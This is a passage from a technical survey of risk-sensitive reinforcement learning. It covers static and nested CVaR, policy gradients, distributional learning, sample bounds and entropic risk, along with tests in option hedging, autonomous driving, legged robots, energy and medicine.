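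For a fixed $s$, the inner problem minimizes an ordinary mean. The only complication is that it depends on the total cost, so the controller must know how much it has already spent. Let $y$ be that running total. With $n$ steps left, the recursion is

$$V_n(x,y) = \min_a \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x,a)\, V_{n-1}\big(x',\, y + c(x,a)\big), \qquad V_0(x,y) = \max(y-s,\,0).$$

This is a standard Bellman equation for the pair $(x,y)$. David Kreps proposed summarizing the past this way in 1977, and Farhi's routing method uses the same idea when it adds the points still needed to the state. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* extends the approach to other utility functions by changing $V_0$. Exponential utility doesn't need the extra variable, as in Howard and Matheson's recursion. With discounting, the state needs a third component to record how far the discount factor has shrunk.

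On the icy morning, the enlarged state makes the robot keep to its plan. One of the best values of $s$ the evening before is 20, and the controller still uses it when the morning turns out icy. Going exceeds this value by 18 on average and waiting by 30, so the robot goes. It would wait only if someone recalculated $s$ that morning. Wang and Chapman call this a precommitment policy because it depends on the state in which the run began and the level of risk aversion chosen then.

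The summary can be a maximum instead of a sum. In a stormwater system, damage may depend on the highest level the water reaches, so Chapman and colleagues let $y$ record the highest cost so far and minimize the CVaR of that maximum.

An extra variable makes the computation much slower. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, compared the two criteria on a thermostat and a stormwater system. Wang and Chapman give the running times:

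| System | State variables | Steps | Processor cores | Exponential utility | Static CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 12 | 4 | 2 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Stormwater | 2 | 48 | 30 | 10 minutes | 136 hours |

For the stormwater system, CVaR took about 800 times as long. The exact ratio means little because the researchers had not optimized their code for speed. But a grid with one more dimension always has many more points. In one respect, static CVaR is still far easier than a limit on variance, because the problem is an ordinary one for each $s$.

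This effort gives the designer a number that people can understand. A city council can understand "the average spill in the worst 5% of months", while $\theta$ has a simple meaning only when the mean-variance approximation holds. Smith and Chapman found cases in which raising the risk aversion of exponential utility increased both the mean and the variance of the cost.

### Is time consistency a requirement of reason?

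*Dynamic coherent risk measures* makes consistency an axiom, on the ground that judgments of risk should not contradict each other over time. An operator who violates it can lose money. In the icy-morning problem, the operator would pay up to 12 the evening before to have the robot set to go, because that plan's CVaR is 12 lower. If the morning is icy, the same operator would pay up to 150 to reverse the setting. The robot would then wait, which it could have done without either payment.

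The reversal also violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's rules. On the icy morning, the operator prefers waiting to going. The evening before, each option comes mixed with the same 90% chance of no cost, and the preference flips. Anyone who accepts these rules must therefore reject static CVaR, even for a single gamble. But the rules can be questioned. Foellmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, explain that relaxing them in certain ways leads from expected utility to coherent and convex risk measures, and they connect the convexity of these measures with distrust of the probability model, which can be justified.

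One argument for treating consistency as a convenience is that a machine can be bound to its plan. The operator loses money only by intervening twice, and a robot that keeps $s = 20$ in memory doesn't revise its plan. If a regulator limits the average damage in the worst 5% of years, the nested risk doesn't measure that average, however consistent it is. Wang and Chapman similarly complain that a composition of risk measures is hard to relate to any specific safety requirement.

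Marthe and colleagues proved that the mean and exponential utility are the only continuous criteria for the total return that a recursion on the original states can always optimize. Of these, only the mean is coherent. The worst case is also coherent and has such a recursion, but it is not continuous. A designer who wants a criterion between the mean and the worst case must therefore give up coherence, a measure applied directly to the total return, or a recursion on the original states.

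The better choice depends on who is accountable for the later decisions. In a cancer treatment, a doctor reviews the plan at each cycle with the patient as they are now. It would be hard to justify a dangerous drug on the grounds that the average over all bad cases favored it before treatment began. A measure that is applied separately at each stage suits this situation, even if its value for the whole treatment means little. It also suits a model that may be wrong at every step, since the nested opponent can change the probabilities each time. For a stormwater controller that runs unattended and is evaluated on a season's total spill, static CVaR is closer to what the city wants, provided nobody resets the target halfway through the season.

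## Learning at scale: policy gradients, return distributions and sample bounds, 2010 to 2026

Static CVaR took 136 hours to compute for a stormwater system with only two state variables, even with an exact model. A walking robot has too many state variables for a table or grid, and its designer usually has a simulator instead of a list of probabilities. From about 2010, researchers looked for risk-averse methods that learn from sampled runs and can work with neural networks. Some developed methods that adjust the policy directly, some developed methods that learn the whole distribution of the return, and some proved how much data a risk-averse learner needs. From here on, outcomes are rewards again, so a higher CVaR is better.

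### Gradients of variance and CVaR

A policy-gradient method writes the policy as a formula with adjustable parameters $w$, such as the weights of a neural network, and moves them in the direction that improves the objective. If $\pi_w(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, that direction for the mean return is

$$\nabla_w \mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}[G\,L], \qquad L = \sum_t \nabla_w \ln \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t).$$

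The vector $L$, called the score, points toward parameters that would have made the run's actions more likely. The transition probabilities do not depend on $w$, so they drop out of $L$, and the learner can compute it without knowing them.

The variance is the mean of $G^2$ minus the square of the mean, so its gradient is

$$\nabla_w \mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}[G^2 L] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[G]\,\mathbb{E}[G\,L].$$

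The last term multiplies two averages, so a learner that estimates both from the same run gets a biased estimate. The learner therefore needs a second independent run or a separate running estimate of the mean. Aviv Tamar and colleagues published a variance method based on such gradients in 2012.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: A Constrained Optimization Viewpoint* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018) describes another way to estimate the variance of the return. Sobel's equation for the variance lacks monotonicity, a property that policy iteration relies on. A learner can instead solve an equation for the mean of the squared return by repeated updates, then subtract the square of the mean return to get the variance. Because finding the best policy under a variance limit is NP-hard, Prashanth and Fu settle for a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

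For CVaR, the gradient follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which for rewards is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_s \Big\{ s - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(s-G,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The best $s$ is the value-at-risk, $\nu$. At a maximum, a small change in $s$ has no effect, so only the changing probabilities of the runs matter:

$$\nabla_w \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(G-\nu)\,\mathbf{1}\{G<\nu\}\,L\big].$$

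The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{G<\nu\}$ is 1 for runs with a return below $\nu$ and 0 for the rest, so only about $\alpha N$ of the $N$ runs in a batch contribute. At $\alpha = 0.05$, that is about 50 runs in a batch of 1,000.

The delivery robot can do even worse if it currently takes the fast route half the time. The 5% quantile is then 4, the slow route's return, and only collisions fall below it. The true gradient with respect to the probability of going fast is about −101, which strongly favors the slow route. The batch estimates are right on average, but about 61% of batches of 100 trips contain no collision and give a gradient of exactly zero. A batch with one collision gives about −202.

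*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014), by Tamar and colleagues, uses importance sampling to reduce this problem. If the simulator makes collisions on the fast route 20 times as common and the learner divides each collision's weight by 20, the expected gradient stays the same and far fewer batches are empty. This works only for failures the designer has anticipated and knows how to make more common. The learner must also estimate $\nu$ from its data, which biases the gradient. Tamar and colleagues analyze this bias and prove that their method still converges to a local optimum.

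Two other papers from the same year gave similar guarantees for related problems. In *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) optimize a combination of the mean and CVaR. One of their methods is an actor-critic, in which the actor adjusts the policy and the critic estimates its value. In *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, Prashanth (2014) minimizes the expected total of one cost while limiting the CVaR of another.

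The shortage of useful runs remains a problem, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) describes sample inefficiency as a significant challenge. Its method uses gradients of the return's quantiles. This objective is closely related to CVaR, which is the average of the quantiles below level $\alpha$. In tests where the researchers could check whether a policy was risk-averse, the method needed significantly less data than CVaR gradients alone.

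A network that does not receive the running total of rewards as an input may be unable to represent the best policy for static CVaR, and more data cannot fix this.

### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning uses every run, including the good ones. It estimates the distribution of the return from each state and action, and the designer can then compute any risk measure from that estimate. Tetsuro Morimura and colleagues developed such methods in 2010, and Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos brought the idea to deep learning in 2017. For a fixed policy, the return $Z$ satisfies

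$$Z(s,a) \overset{d}{=} r + \gamma\, Z(s',a'),$$

where the symbol means that the two sides have the same distribution. Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the earliest work in this line still chose actions by their mean return.

In 2018, Dabney and colleagues represented the distribution by its quantiles. For each state and action, the learner keeps $m$ numbers $q_1, \dots, q_m$, where $q_i$ estimates the quantile at level $\tau_i = (2i-1)/(2m)$. When it observes a sampled return $y$, it updates each one:

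$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \eta\,\big(\tau_i - \mathbf{1}\{y < q_i\}\big).$$

At the 5% level, an outcome above the estimate raises it by $0.05\eta$, and an outcome below lowers it by $0.95\eta$. These steps balance when 5% of outcomes lie below the estimate. Neuneier and Mihatsch's asymmetric rule finds an expectile instead, because its steps also depend on how far the outcome is from the estimate. In a task with several steps, the learner uses $r + \gamma q_j(s',a')$ as the sample $y$, for each quantile $q_j$ of the next state, so it doesn't have to wait for the full return.

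The designer computes the CVaR by averaging the lowest quantiles. With 100 quantiles for the fast route, the lowest is −500 and the other 99 are 10, so the average of the lowest five is −92, the correct 5% CVaR. With 20 quantiles, the lowest represents the 2.5% level, where the outcome is 10. The collision disappears from the learned distribution, and both the mean and the CVaR come out as 10. Dabney and colleagues also developed a network that takes the level as an input and can estimate any quantile. Its training data must still include enough collisions for it to learn the lowest quantiles.

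### Why the best CVaR at each step can be the wrong choice

In 2022, Shiau Hong Lim and Ilyas Malik showed that the obvious way to act on return distributions, choosing in each state the action whose return has the highest CVaR, can lead to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

In the icy-morning problem, following the rule misses the static optimum. On an icy morning, the 10% CVaR is −50 for waiting and −200 for going, so the robot waits. But when evaluated the evening before, the plan to go has the better CVaR, at −38.

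The rule doesn't optimize nested CVaR either, because it evaluates an early decision by the static CVaR of everything that follows. If a collision on the fast route requires ice and then a slide, the route's static 5% CVaR is −92 and its nested CVaR is −500. When the only alternative is a certain loss of 200, a learner following the rule takes the fast route, but one optimizing nested CVaR would accept the loss.

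To fix this, Lim and Malik carry the threshold $s$ from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula through the run, adjusting it for each reward. The learner then picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below that threshold.

Another shortcut replaced the running total with a changing risk level. At each step, the opponent in CVaR's worst-case formulation divides the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases among the possible next states, and each next state gets its own risk level. For a fixed policy, this gives the correct CVaR. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues used the same idea in a dynamic program to find the best policy, and others adopted it. In 2023, Jia Lin Hau and colleagues showed that this program can fail to find the best policy, no matter how finely the risk levels are divided.

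A single decision is enough to show the failure. Suppose half of all mornings are mild and pay 60. On an icy morning, waiting pays 20, and going pays 100 or −20 with equal probability. At $\alpha = 0.5$, both plans have a CVaR of 20:

- If the robot waits, the worst half consists of all the icy mornings, which pay 20.
- If it goes, the worst half consists of the trips that pay −20 and an equal number of mild mornings that pay 60.

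The dynamic program returns 30, which no plan can achieve, because it lets the robot choose its action after seeing what share of the worst half the opponent has made icy mornings. If icy mornings make up all of the worst half, the robot can go, and if they make up only half of it, the robot can wait. The opponent's best choice against such a robot is three quarters, which gives 30. A real robot must commit to a plan first, and the opponent can then choose the worst share for that plan.

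The corresponding decomposition is valid for value-at-risk. To guarantee a given total with 95% probability, the controller can divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among the possible next states. It chooses both the division and the actions to raise the guaranteed total, so the order of these two choices doesn't matter.

Quantiles can be hard to learn even when they satisfy a valid recursion. If a route's collision rate is 4.9%, the 5% quantile of its return is 10, but at 5.1% it is −500. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026) handles such jumps by averaging the quantiles just below the target level. Its bound on the learner's losses includes a term that grows like $e^{\tau/\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the distance from the target level $\tau$ to the nearest jump below it. With a collision rate of 1%, $\rho$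 is 0.04 and this term is about 3.5. At 4.9%, $\rho$ is 0.001 and the term is about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The paper also proves that some loss proportional to $1/\rho$ is unavoidable.

Computing an exact quantile of the return can be extremely hard, even with a known model and a fixed policy. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove that the problem is PP-hard even with two states and one action, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. For example, if each of 40 steps has its own reward and a coin toss decides whether it is received, there are about a trillion combinations, and the quantile depends on how many of them fall below a given total. As with variance, the difficulty arises when rewards can be large and precise.

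### Why caution costs data

Borkar proved that a learner can eventually find the best policy for exponential utility, but did not show how long this takes. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: Near-Optimal Risk-Sample Tradeoff in Regret* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gave the first regret bounds for a learner with no model or simulator. Regret here is the difference in certainty equivalent between the best policy and the one the learner used, added up over all runs.

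Each run has $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and there are $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ runs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best method in Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, has a regret of at most

$$\frac{e^{\theta H}-1}{\theta H}\,\sqrt{H^3 S A K}.$$

The first factor approaches 1 as $\theta$ approaches zero. The 2020 paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid a similar factor with $\theta H/2$ in the exponent, once $H$ and $K$ are large enough. Since the average regret per run shrinks only with the square root of $K$, a factor of 10 in the bound means 100 times as many runs. For a task with ten steps, the two bounds suggest the following increases over a risk-neutral learner:

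| $\theta$ | Even gamble that is just acceptable | Increase in runs, lower bound | Increase in runs, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Gain 10 or lose 5 | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 0.5 | Gain 2 or lose 1 | 20 times | 870 times |
| 1 | Gain 1 or lose 0.5 | 870 times | 4.9 million times |

A cautious learner needs more data because rare events matter more to it. Suppose an action normally leads to a total of 10 but may have a flaw that gives it a 0.67% chance of leading to 0, and the learner doesn't know whether the flaw exists. If it does, a risk-neutral learner that misses it overestimates the action's value by only 0.07. At $\theta = 0.5$, the flaw lowers the certainty equivalent from 10 to 8.6, so a cautious learner has to find out whether it exists, even though it would appear only about once in 150 runs. Fei and colleagues describe this as a link between two kinds of uncertainty that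 risk-neutral analysis can treat separately, because a learner that is more sensitive to chance is harmed more by what it doesn't know.

The 2020 upper bound had an additional factor of roughly $e^{\theta H^2}$, about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for ten steps at $\theta = 0.5$. This factor came from the analysis. The learner estimates the expected value of $e^{-\theta G}$, which can be as small as $e^{-\theta H}$, so taking its logarithm can magnify an error by $e^{\theta H}$. The 2020 proof incurred this magnification at every step, while the 2021 proof works with the exponentials throughout and takes the logarithm only once, at the end. The 2021 algorithm also changes the bonus that makes little-tried actions look better than the data suggest. The bonus now shrinks as fewer steps remain, because the estimate can then be off by less.

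Because of the bonus, the learner explores optimistically even though its objective is cautious. A robot using this method would try an unfamiliar route because it might be good, and would crash if the route turned out to be bad. The bounds limit how much the learner loses in total, but they do not make it safe while it learns.

A sample bound with the horizon $H$ in its exponent can be too pessimistic. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) replaces $H$ with the largest achievable total reward. In a 100-step task whose only reward is at most 1 and comes at the end, the exponent at $\theta = 0.1$ falls from 10 to 0.1, which reduces the exponential factor from about 22,000 to about 1.1.

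Applying exponential utility at each step, as Porteus did, doesn't remove the problem. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2026) studies this nested criterion for a learner that can simulate any action from any state. Its bound on the number of samples grows with $e^{\theta/(1-\gamma)}$. At $\theta = 0.1$, raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases this factor from 2.7 to about 22,000.

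Nested coherent measures have a similar drawback. Ruszczyński and Zhang propose a measure that is easy to estimate by repeatedly drawing $N$ possible next states, keeping the worst of them each time and averaging the results. With $N = 2$, the robot would judge the fast route as if its collision rate were 1.99%. The average is unbiased, unlike estimates of most other risk measures from a few samples. Their learner works with features of states instead of a table, but its regret bound contains a factor of $N^{H-1}$, which is 512 for two draws and ten steps.

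In each case, the factor reflects how much the imaginary opponent can raise the probability of a bad run. This limit grows exponentially with the number of steps under exponential utility or a nested measure, but stays at $1/\alpha$ under static CVaR. Estimating a policy's CVaR therefore takes roughly $1/\alpha$ times as many runs as estimating its mean, if returns have a similar range. This is a practical reason to use static CVaR for long tasks with little data, even though it is inconsistent over time.

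### Total rewards without discounting

Many tasks, such as delivering a parcel, end at some point and give no reason to discount. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, developed Q-learning for the exponential utility of the undiscounted total. With $\delta$ for the temporal-difference error, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big(1 - e^{-\theta\delta}\big).$$

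An entry stops changing on average when the mean of $e^{-\theta\delta}$ is 1, which happens exactly when the entry equals the certainty equivalent. This is the exponential case of the general rule that Shen and colleagues studied. For the robot at $\theta = 0.01$, the fast route's entry settles at −87. A safe trip then raises it by about $0.62\eta$, and a collision lowers it by about $61\eta$.

Without discounting, the update no longer shrinks every error, so the usual convergence proof fails. Su and colleagues instead use the fact that raising the values of later states never lowers the value of an earlier one. They prove convergence with probability 1 under the usual conditions for Q-learning, provided that the temporal-difference errors also stay within preset bounds. If an error leaves these bounds, the algorithm marks the value as minus infinity. This may be correct, because the exponential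 of a long run of losses can have an infinite mean when $\theta$ is large, even if the task is certain to end. But an unlucky sequence of samples can also push an error outside the bounds when the true value is finite.

The paper also covers entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup_{\theta>0}\Big\{ -\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta X}\big] + \frac{1}{\theta}\ln\alpha \Big\}.$$

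Entropic value at risk (EVaR) is a coherent risk measure, and the designer chooses its level $\alpha$ instead of the parameter $\theta$ of the exponential objective. The learner solves the exponential problem for a list of values of $\theta$ and keeps the best result. This is valid because the policy and $\theta$ are both chosen to maximize the same expression. The resulting policy depends only on the present state, and with a suitable list its EVaR comes as close as desired to the best static EVaR.

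For the robot's fast route, the 5% EVaR is about −382 and the CVaR is −92, so EVaR is not the close approximation to VaR and CVaR that Su and colleagues describe. The two values differ because the opponent behind CVaR can raise the collision rate from 1% to 20%, while the one behind EVaR can raise it to 77%.

In their test on a small grid with a cliff, the values learned at $\alpha = 0.2$ approached the exact ones after about 20,000 samples, and the policy's returns were all above 0, with a mean of 1.92. The policy presented as optimal for $\alpha = 0.6$ had a mean return of −0.074, but it cannot be optimal. EVaR never exceeds the mean and never falls below the worst outcome, so at $\alpha = 0.6$ the first policy's EVaR is above 0 and the second's is below 0.

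### Exponential utility with neural networks

An earlier actor-critic in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* came with a guarantee against a wrong model. Let $c$ be the policy's certainty equivalent, $R_{\max}$ the highest possible return and $\epsilon$ the relative entropy between the true distribution of runs and the assumed one. For any $x$ below $R_{\max}$,

$$P(G \le x) \le \frac{R_{\max} - c + \epsilon/\theta}{R_{\max} - x}.$$

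For the fast route at $\theta = 0.001$, if the true collision rate is 2% instead of 1%, the bound on the chance of a collision is 2.07%. This is more useful to an operator than a bound on the mean, but it still requires an estimate of how wrong the model might be.

That method's critic stored the expected exponential. If each step gives a reward of 1 and $\theta = 1$, the exponential for a 200-step run is about $10^{-87}$, too small for the number format that most neural networks use. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, by Granados and Pacheco, has the network output the logarithm instead. The training error still contains exponentials, so the method rescales them within each batch and cuts off extreme values. On a pole-balancing task, the method found an optimal policy at all four risk settings tested, while the version without these changes did so at only one.

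Granados and Pacheco prove formulas for the policy gradient under static exponential utility with a finite horizon and no discounting. For a policy stored as a table, they also prove that a small enough step along an approximate gradient, computed from another policy's data, never makes the policy worse from any state. They do not prove that the neural-network version converges. Its critic multiplies the next state's value by a discount factor. If this factor is below 1, the critic estimates Porteus's nested criterion rather than the static one the theorems cover.

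Jonnalagadda and colleagues work with the nested criterion from the start. They prove that policy iteration finds the criterion's optimum when the model is known. For learning, they avoid the logarithm of an average by rewriting exponential utility as a game. In this game, an opponent replaces the true distribution $p$ of next states with another, $q$, and pays a relative entropy penalty. Their algorithm learns $q$ from data, and the result is exact only if $q$ is the tilted model, which gives extra weight to bad next states.

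The algorithm, however, trains $q$ to match the transitions it observes. If it succeeds, $q$ equals $p$ and the extra weight on bad states disappears. Jonnalagadda and colleagues acknowledge this, and they show that the critic then performs ordinary risk-neutral learning with an altered reward. Converted back to the original units, the altered reward of a risk-averse learner is

$$r + \frac{\gamma}{\theta}\,\mathcal{H}(p),$$

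where $\mathcal{H}(p)$ is the entropy of the next state, a measure of its unpredictability. The learner thus receives a bonus for unpredictable transitions, the opposite of what a cautious designer wants. If a collision led to a separate state, this bonus would be worth about 50 points per fast trip at $\theta = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, far more than the route's ordinary reward.

They prove that, under several conditions including strong enough regularization, the critic's parameters converge to the minimum of its own training objective, with mean squared error shrinking in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates. The proof establishes how quickly the critic converges, but not that it converges to a risk-averse value. The cautious behavior in their experiments cannot come from risk aversion in a fully fitted critic.

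### Separate caution about chance and ignorance

Most of these methods treat the estimated probabilities as the true ones once learning is over. Han and colleagues instead apply one risk measure to the random outcomes and another to the uncertainty about the model.

Suppose again that the fast route's collision rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. Merging the two possibilities gives a 5% CVaR of −92. With separate measures, the operator first computes the CVaR for each rate, getting −41 and −143, and then averages over the worst half of the models, which gives −143. After a hundred trips without a collision, this average improves to about −95. With more data, the operator would eventually learn which rate is true and would then be cautious only about chance.

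Han and colleagues prove that their learner converges to a nearly optimal policy for its training environment. They reapply both measures at every step, so their criterion, like other nested measures, is pessimistic over long tasks.

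## What tests in failure-sensitive applications have shown

In most published tests, risk-averse learners had milder bad outcomes than the methods they were compared with, and some did so with little or no loss in average performance. But nearly all of these tests were simulations with few severe failures. Several also didn't compare the risk-averse learner with the same learner trained to maximize average performance, which would have been the most informative comparison.

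Villalobos-Arias and colleagues mapped the field by searching six digital libraries for papers on safe or risk-sensitive reinforcement learning from January 2017 to August 2022. The search returned 418 papers, and they kept 72, all of which proposed or extended a method and tested it in at least one experiment. They found no general definition of risk in this literature. Risk meant randomness in the environment in some papers, error states such as a failed landing in others, and a cost or a constraint in others still.

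The mapping sorts papers by type of risk, application and technique but does not combine their failure rates, so readers have to judge from individual studies whether risk-sensitive learners fail less. Some methods are also too new to have a long record. In 2026, *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* still described existing model-free learners for exponential utility as limited to simple tasks, and its own tests used simulated bodies with added hazards.

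### Hedging options

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. A dealer with a portfolio of options on a stock index gains or loses money as the index moves. The portfolio's delta is roughly how much its value changes when the index rises by one point. In delta hedging, the dealer trades the index to cancel the delta. Under textbook assumptions, this would remove the risk if trading were continuous and free. Real trades cost money and happen at intervals, so a reinforcement learning agent might do better than delta hedging.

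In 1998, Neuneier and Mihatsch tested their trading rule on an invented stock. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets* (Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal, 2021) proposed four risk-averse algorithms, partly based on Shen and colleagues' version of that rule. Two of the four have convergence guarantees.

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used real S&P 500 option prices. Each day, their learner chooses what fraction of the full delta hedge to hold. It estimates 99 quantiles of its future profits and tries to maximize their 5% CVaR. They trained it five times on data from 1996 to 2017 and tested it on 40-day episodes between January 2018 and August 2023. The table shows the average profit in the worst 5% of episodes, in the study's scaled units.

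| Market during the episode | Delta hedging | Learner | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile and falling | −201.9 | −184.0 | 8.9% smaller |
| Calmer and falling | −67.6 | −64.6 | 4.4% smaller |
| Calmer and rising | −50.9 | −54.7 | 7.4% larger |
| Volatile and rising | −122.5 | −134.6 | 9.9% larger |
| All episodes | −80.2 | −77.7 | 3.1% smaller |

On average, the learner holds about 95% of the full hedge, and the unhedged remainder is a small bet that the index will fall. This bet protects against a crash but lowers average profit by 0.65 points per episode. The test period included the crash of March 2020 and the decline of 2022. If prices had risen steadily, the same policy would probably have had larger tail losses than delta hedging.

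Simple rules achieved part of the benefit. Chen and colleagues tuned six such rules on the same training data. One keeps the hedge near 95% of a full hedge and trades only when the hedge drifts too far from that level. It improved the average of the worst 5% of outcomes by 1.3 points, about half of the learner's 2.5-point improvement, and raised the average profit by 0.41 points.

The study has no risk-neutral learner, so it cannot show how much of the protection comes from the CVaR objective. The closest comparison is with learners trained on value-at-risk. One trained on the 5% quantile improved the CVaR by 1.9 points. Another, trained on the 1% quantile, only matched delta hedging on that quantile, which depends on just one of the 99 estimates.

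Han and colleagues included a risk-neutral learner when they hedged options on Chinese stock indices. For the SSE 50, an index of Shanghai stocks, the risk-neutral learner lost 99 yuan. A learner that applied CVaR to its uncertainty about the model lost 190 yuan, nearly twice as much, and delta hedging lost 253. But these are total losses in one experiment, and protection against rare, severe losses tends to look wasteful when none occur.

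In *Reinforcement Learning for Option Hedging* (2026), a learner trained to avoid shortfalls had fewer and smaller extreme losses but matched the market's option prices less closely.

### Driving through intersections

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes tests of simulated cars at an intersection without traffic lights, where each episode starts with ten other vehicles. The researchers trained each method five times and tested it on 500 episodes of each maneuver. Their criterion limits an expected cost, and that cost rises when the vehicles' predicted paths overlap. Because it limits only an expected value, the criterion is risk-neutral in Wang and Chapman's sense, although the paper's title uses the term "risk-aware".

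The full method also checks each action before the car takes it, and adjusts the steering and acceleration if the predicted cost is too high. A new network architecture helps it give more weight to the most important vehicles. The table compares the full method with two simpler versions of soft actor-critic, a standard deep learning algorithm.

| Method | Left-turn collisions | Left turns "frozen" | Collisions going straight |
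|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for driving too close | 17.6% | 1.6% | 12.8% |
| Ceiling on expected cost | 17.4% | 2.2% | 11.6% |
| Ceiling, action check and new network | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

A car counts as frozen if it neither crashes nor reaches its goal within 25 seconds, usually because it drives too cautiously. The full method had far fewer collisions without freezing more often, and its average reward on left turns was 46, compared with −49 for the method with the penalty. But the ceiling alone was hardly better than the penalty, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the action check and the network.

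The reward also penalized crashes unusually lightly. The car earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 50 for a collision. If these were the only rewards, a risk-neutral car would set off rather than wait whenever its chance of crashing was below two in three. The researchers suggest that the simpler methods drove fast to avoid accumulating negative rewards. A higher collision penalty might have improved these methods considerably, but the study does not test one.

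Other driving researchers do use CVaR. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) and *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) both train several networks to predict the distribution of the return, and use the disagreement between them as a measure of ignorance. In each state, the car takes the action whose return has the best CVaR. Lim and Malik showed that this rule can produce a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR. Chen and colleagues' hedging learner works similarly, and they call its objective a surrogate for the CVaR of the whole episode. A good test result for such a method shows that the policy is useful, but not that it minimizes the risk its designers meant to minimize.

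### Legged robots

In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) tested a risk-sensitive learner on ANYmal, a physical four-legged robot. Adjusting a single parameter makes the robot more cautious or more daring without changing its reward.

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, maximize the average return subject to a floor on its CVaR. During training, the floor follows the value-at-risk of recent runs. CVaR is never higher than value-at-risk, so the robot keeps falling short of the floor, and training keeps pushing it to improve its worst runs. The floor is therefore useful for training, but an operator could not cite it as a safety limit.

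One study trained 2,048 simulated robots in parallel on flat ground, with noisy sensors and varying joint strength. Training took about 15 minutes. In ten training runs with $\alpha = 0.25$, the study's method improved more slowly at first than PPO, a standard risk-neutral algorithm, but ended with a similar average return. Two methods that maximized CVaR directly learned less from their successes because they gave good episodes little weight.

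The difference appeared when Zeng and Dixit tested the policies in eight simulated settings that the robots had not trained in, with altered mechanics, unexpected contacts, noisier sensors or rougher terrain. Their method had nearly twice PPO's performance, on average and in the tail. They also tested it on a physical robot, a Unitree Go2, on unfamiliar terrain and report that risk-aware behavior improved its success. These findings are consistent with the control theorists' results on inaccurate models.

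The simulated results measure return, which mostly rewards the robot for moving at the commanded speed, and do not count falls. The listed reward terms also include no separate penalty for falling. A risk-neutral robot trained with such a penalty might have narrowed the gap.

### Energy and medical treatment

Risk aversion makes no difference when the policy with the best average also has the best tail. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with an invented energy-storage system, where each step's cost depends on the power exchanged with the main network. The aim is to minimize the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average of the worst 10% of single-step costs. The best policy cycles the storage level through 0.4, 1.6 and 1.0, with a CVaR of 18.4 and a mean cost of 7.9. No other policy that the researchers considered does better on either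 measure, so a risk-neutral learner that found this policy would have done just as well.

In a real system, it matters which cost the risk measure applies to. *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to the cost of cutting off customers' power, across many combinations of solar output and demand. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines CVaR with the average operating cost to plan for electricity grids and reservoirs.

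Medicine provides the clearest example of giving up a little average performance for much better worst cases, although the researchers computed the solutions by optimization instead of learning. *Risk-Averse Antibiotics Time Machine Problem* (2025) looks for sequences of antibiotics that turn resistant bacteria back into a treatable form. For one starting strain and a five-step plan, the risk-neutral solution scores 0.55 on average but 0.00 on average in its worst 10% of cases. The risk-averse solution averages 0.52 overall and 0.31 in its worst 10%. The researchers use this case to motivate their method, so it may be more favorable than most.

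*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) reports results from a simplified simulator of HIV treatment, averaged over five training runs. The learner maximized a mixture of the mean and the 10% CVaR of the whole return, and did better than risk-neutral learners on both measures.

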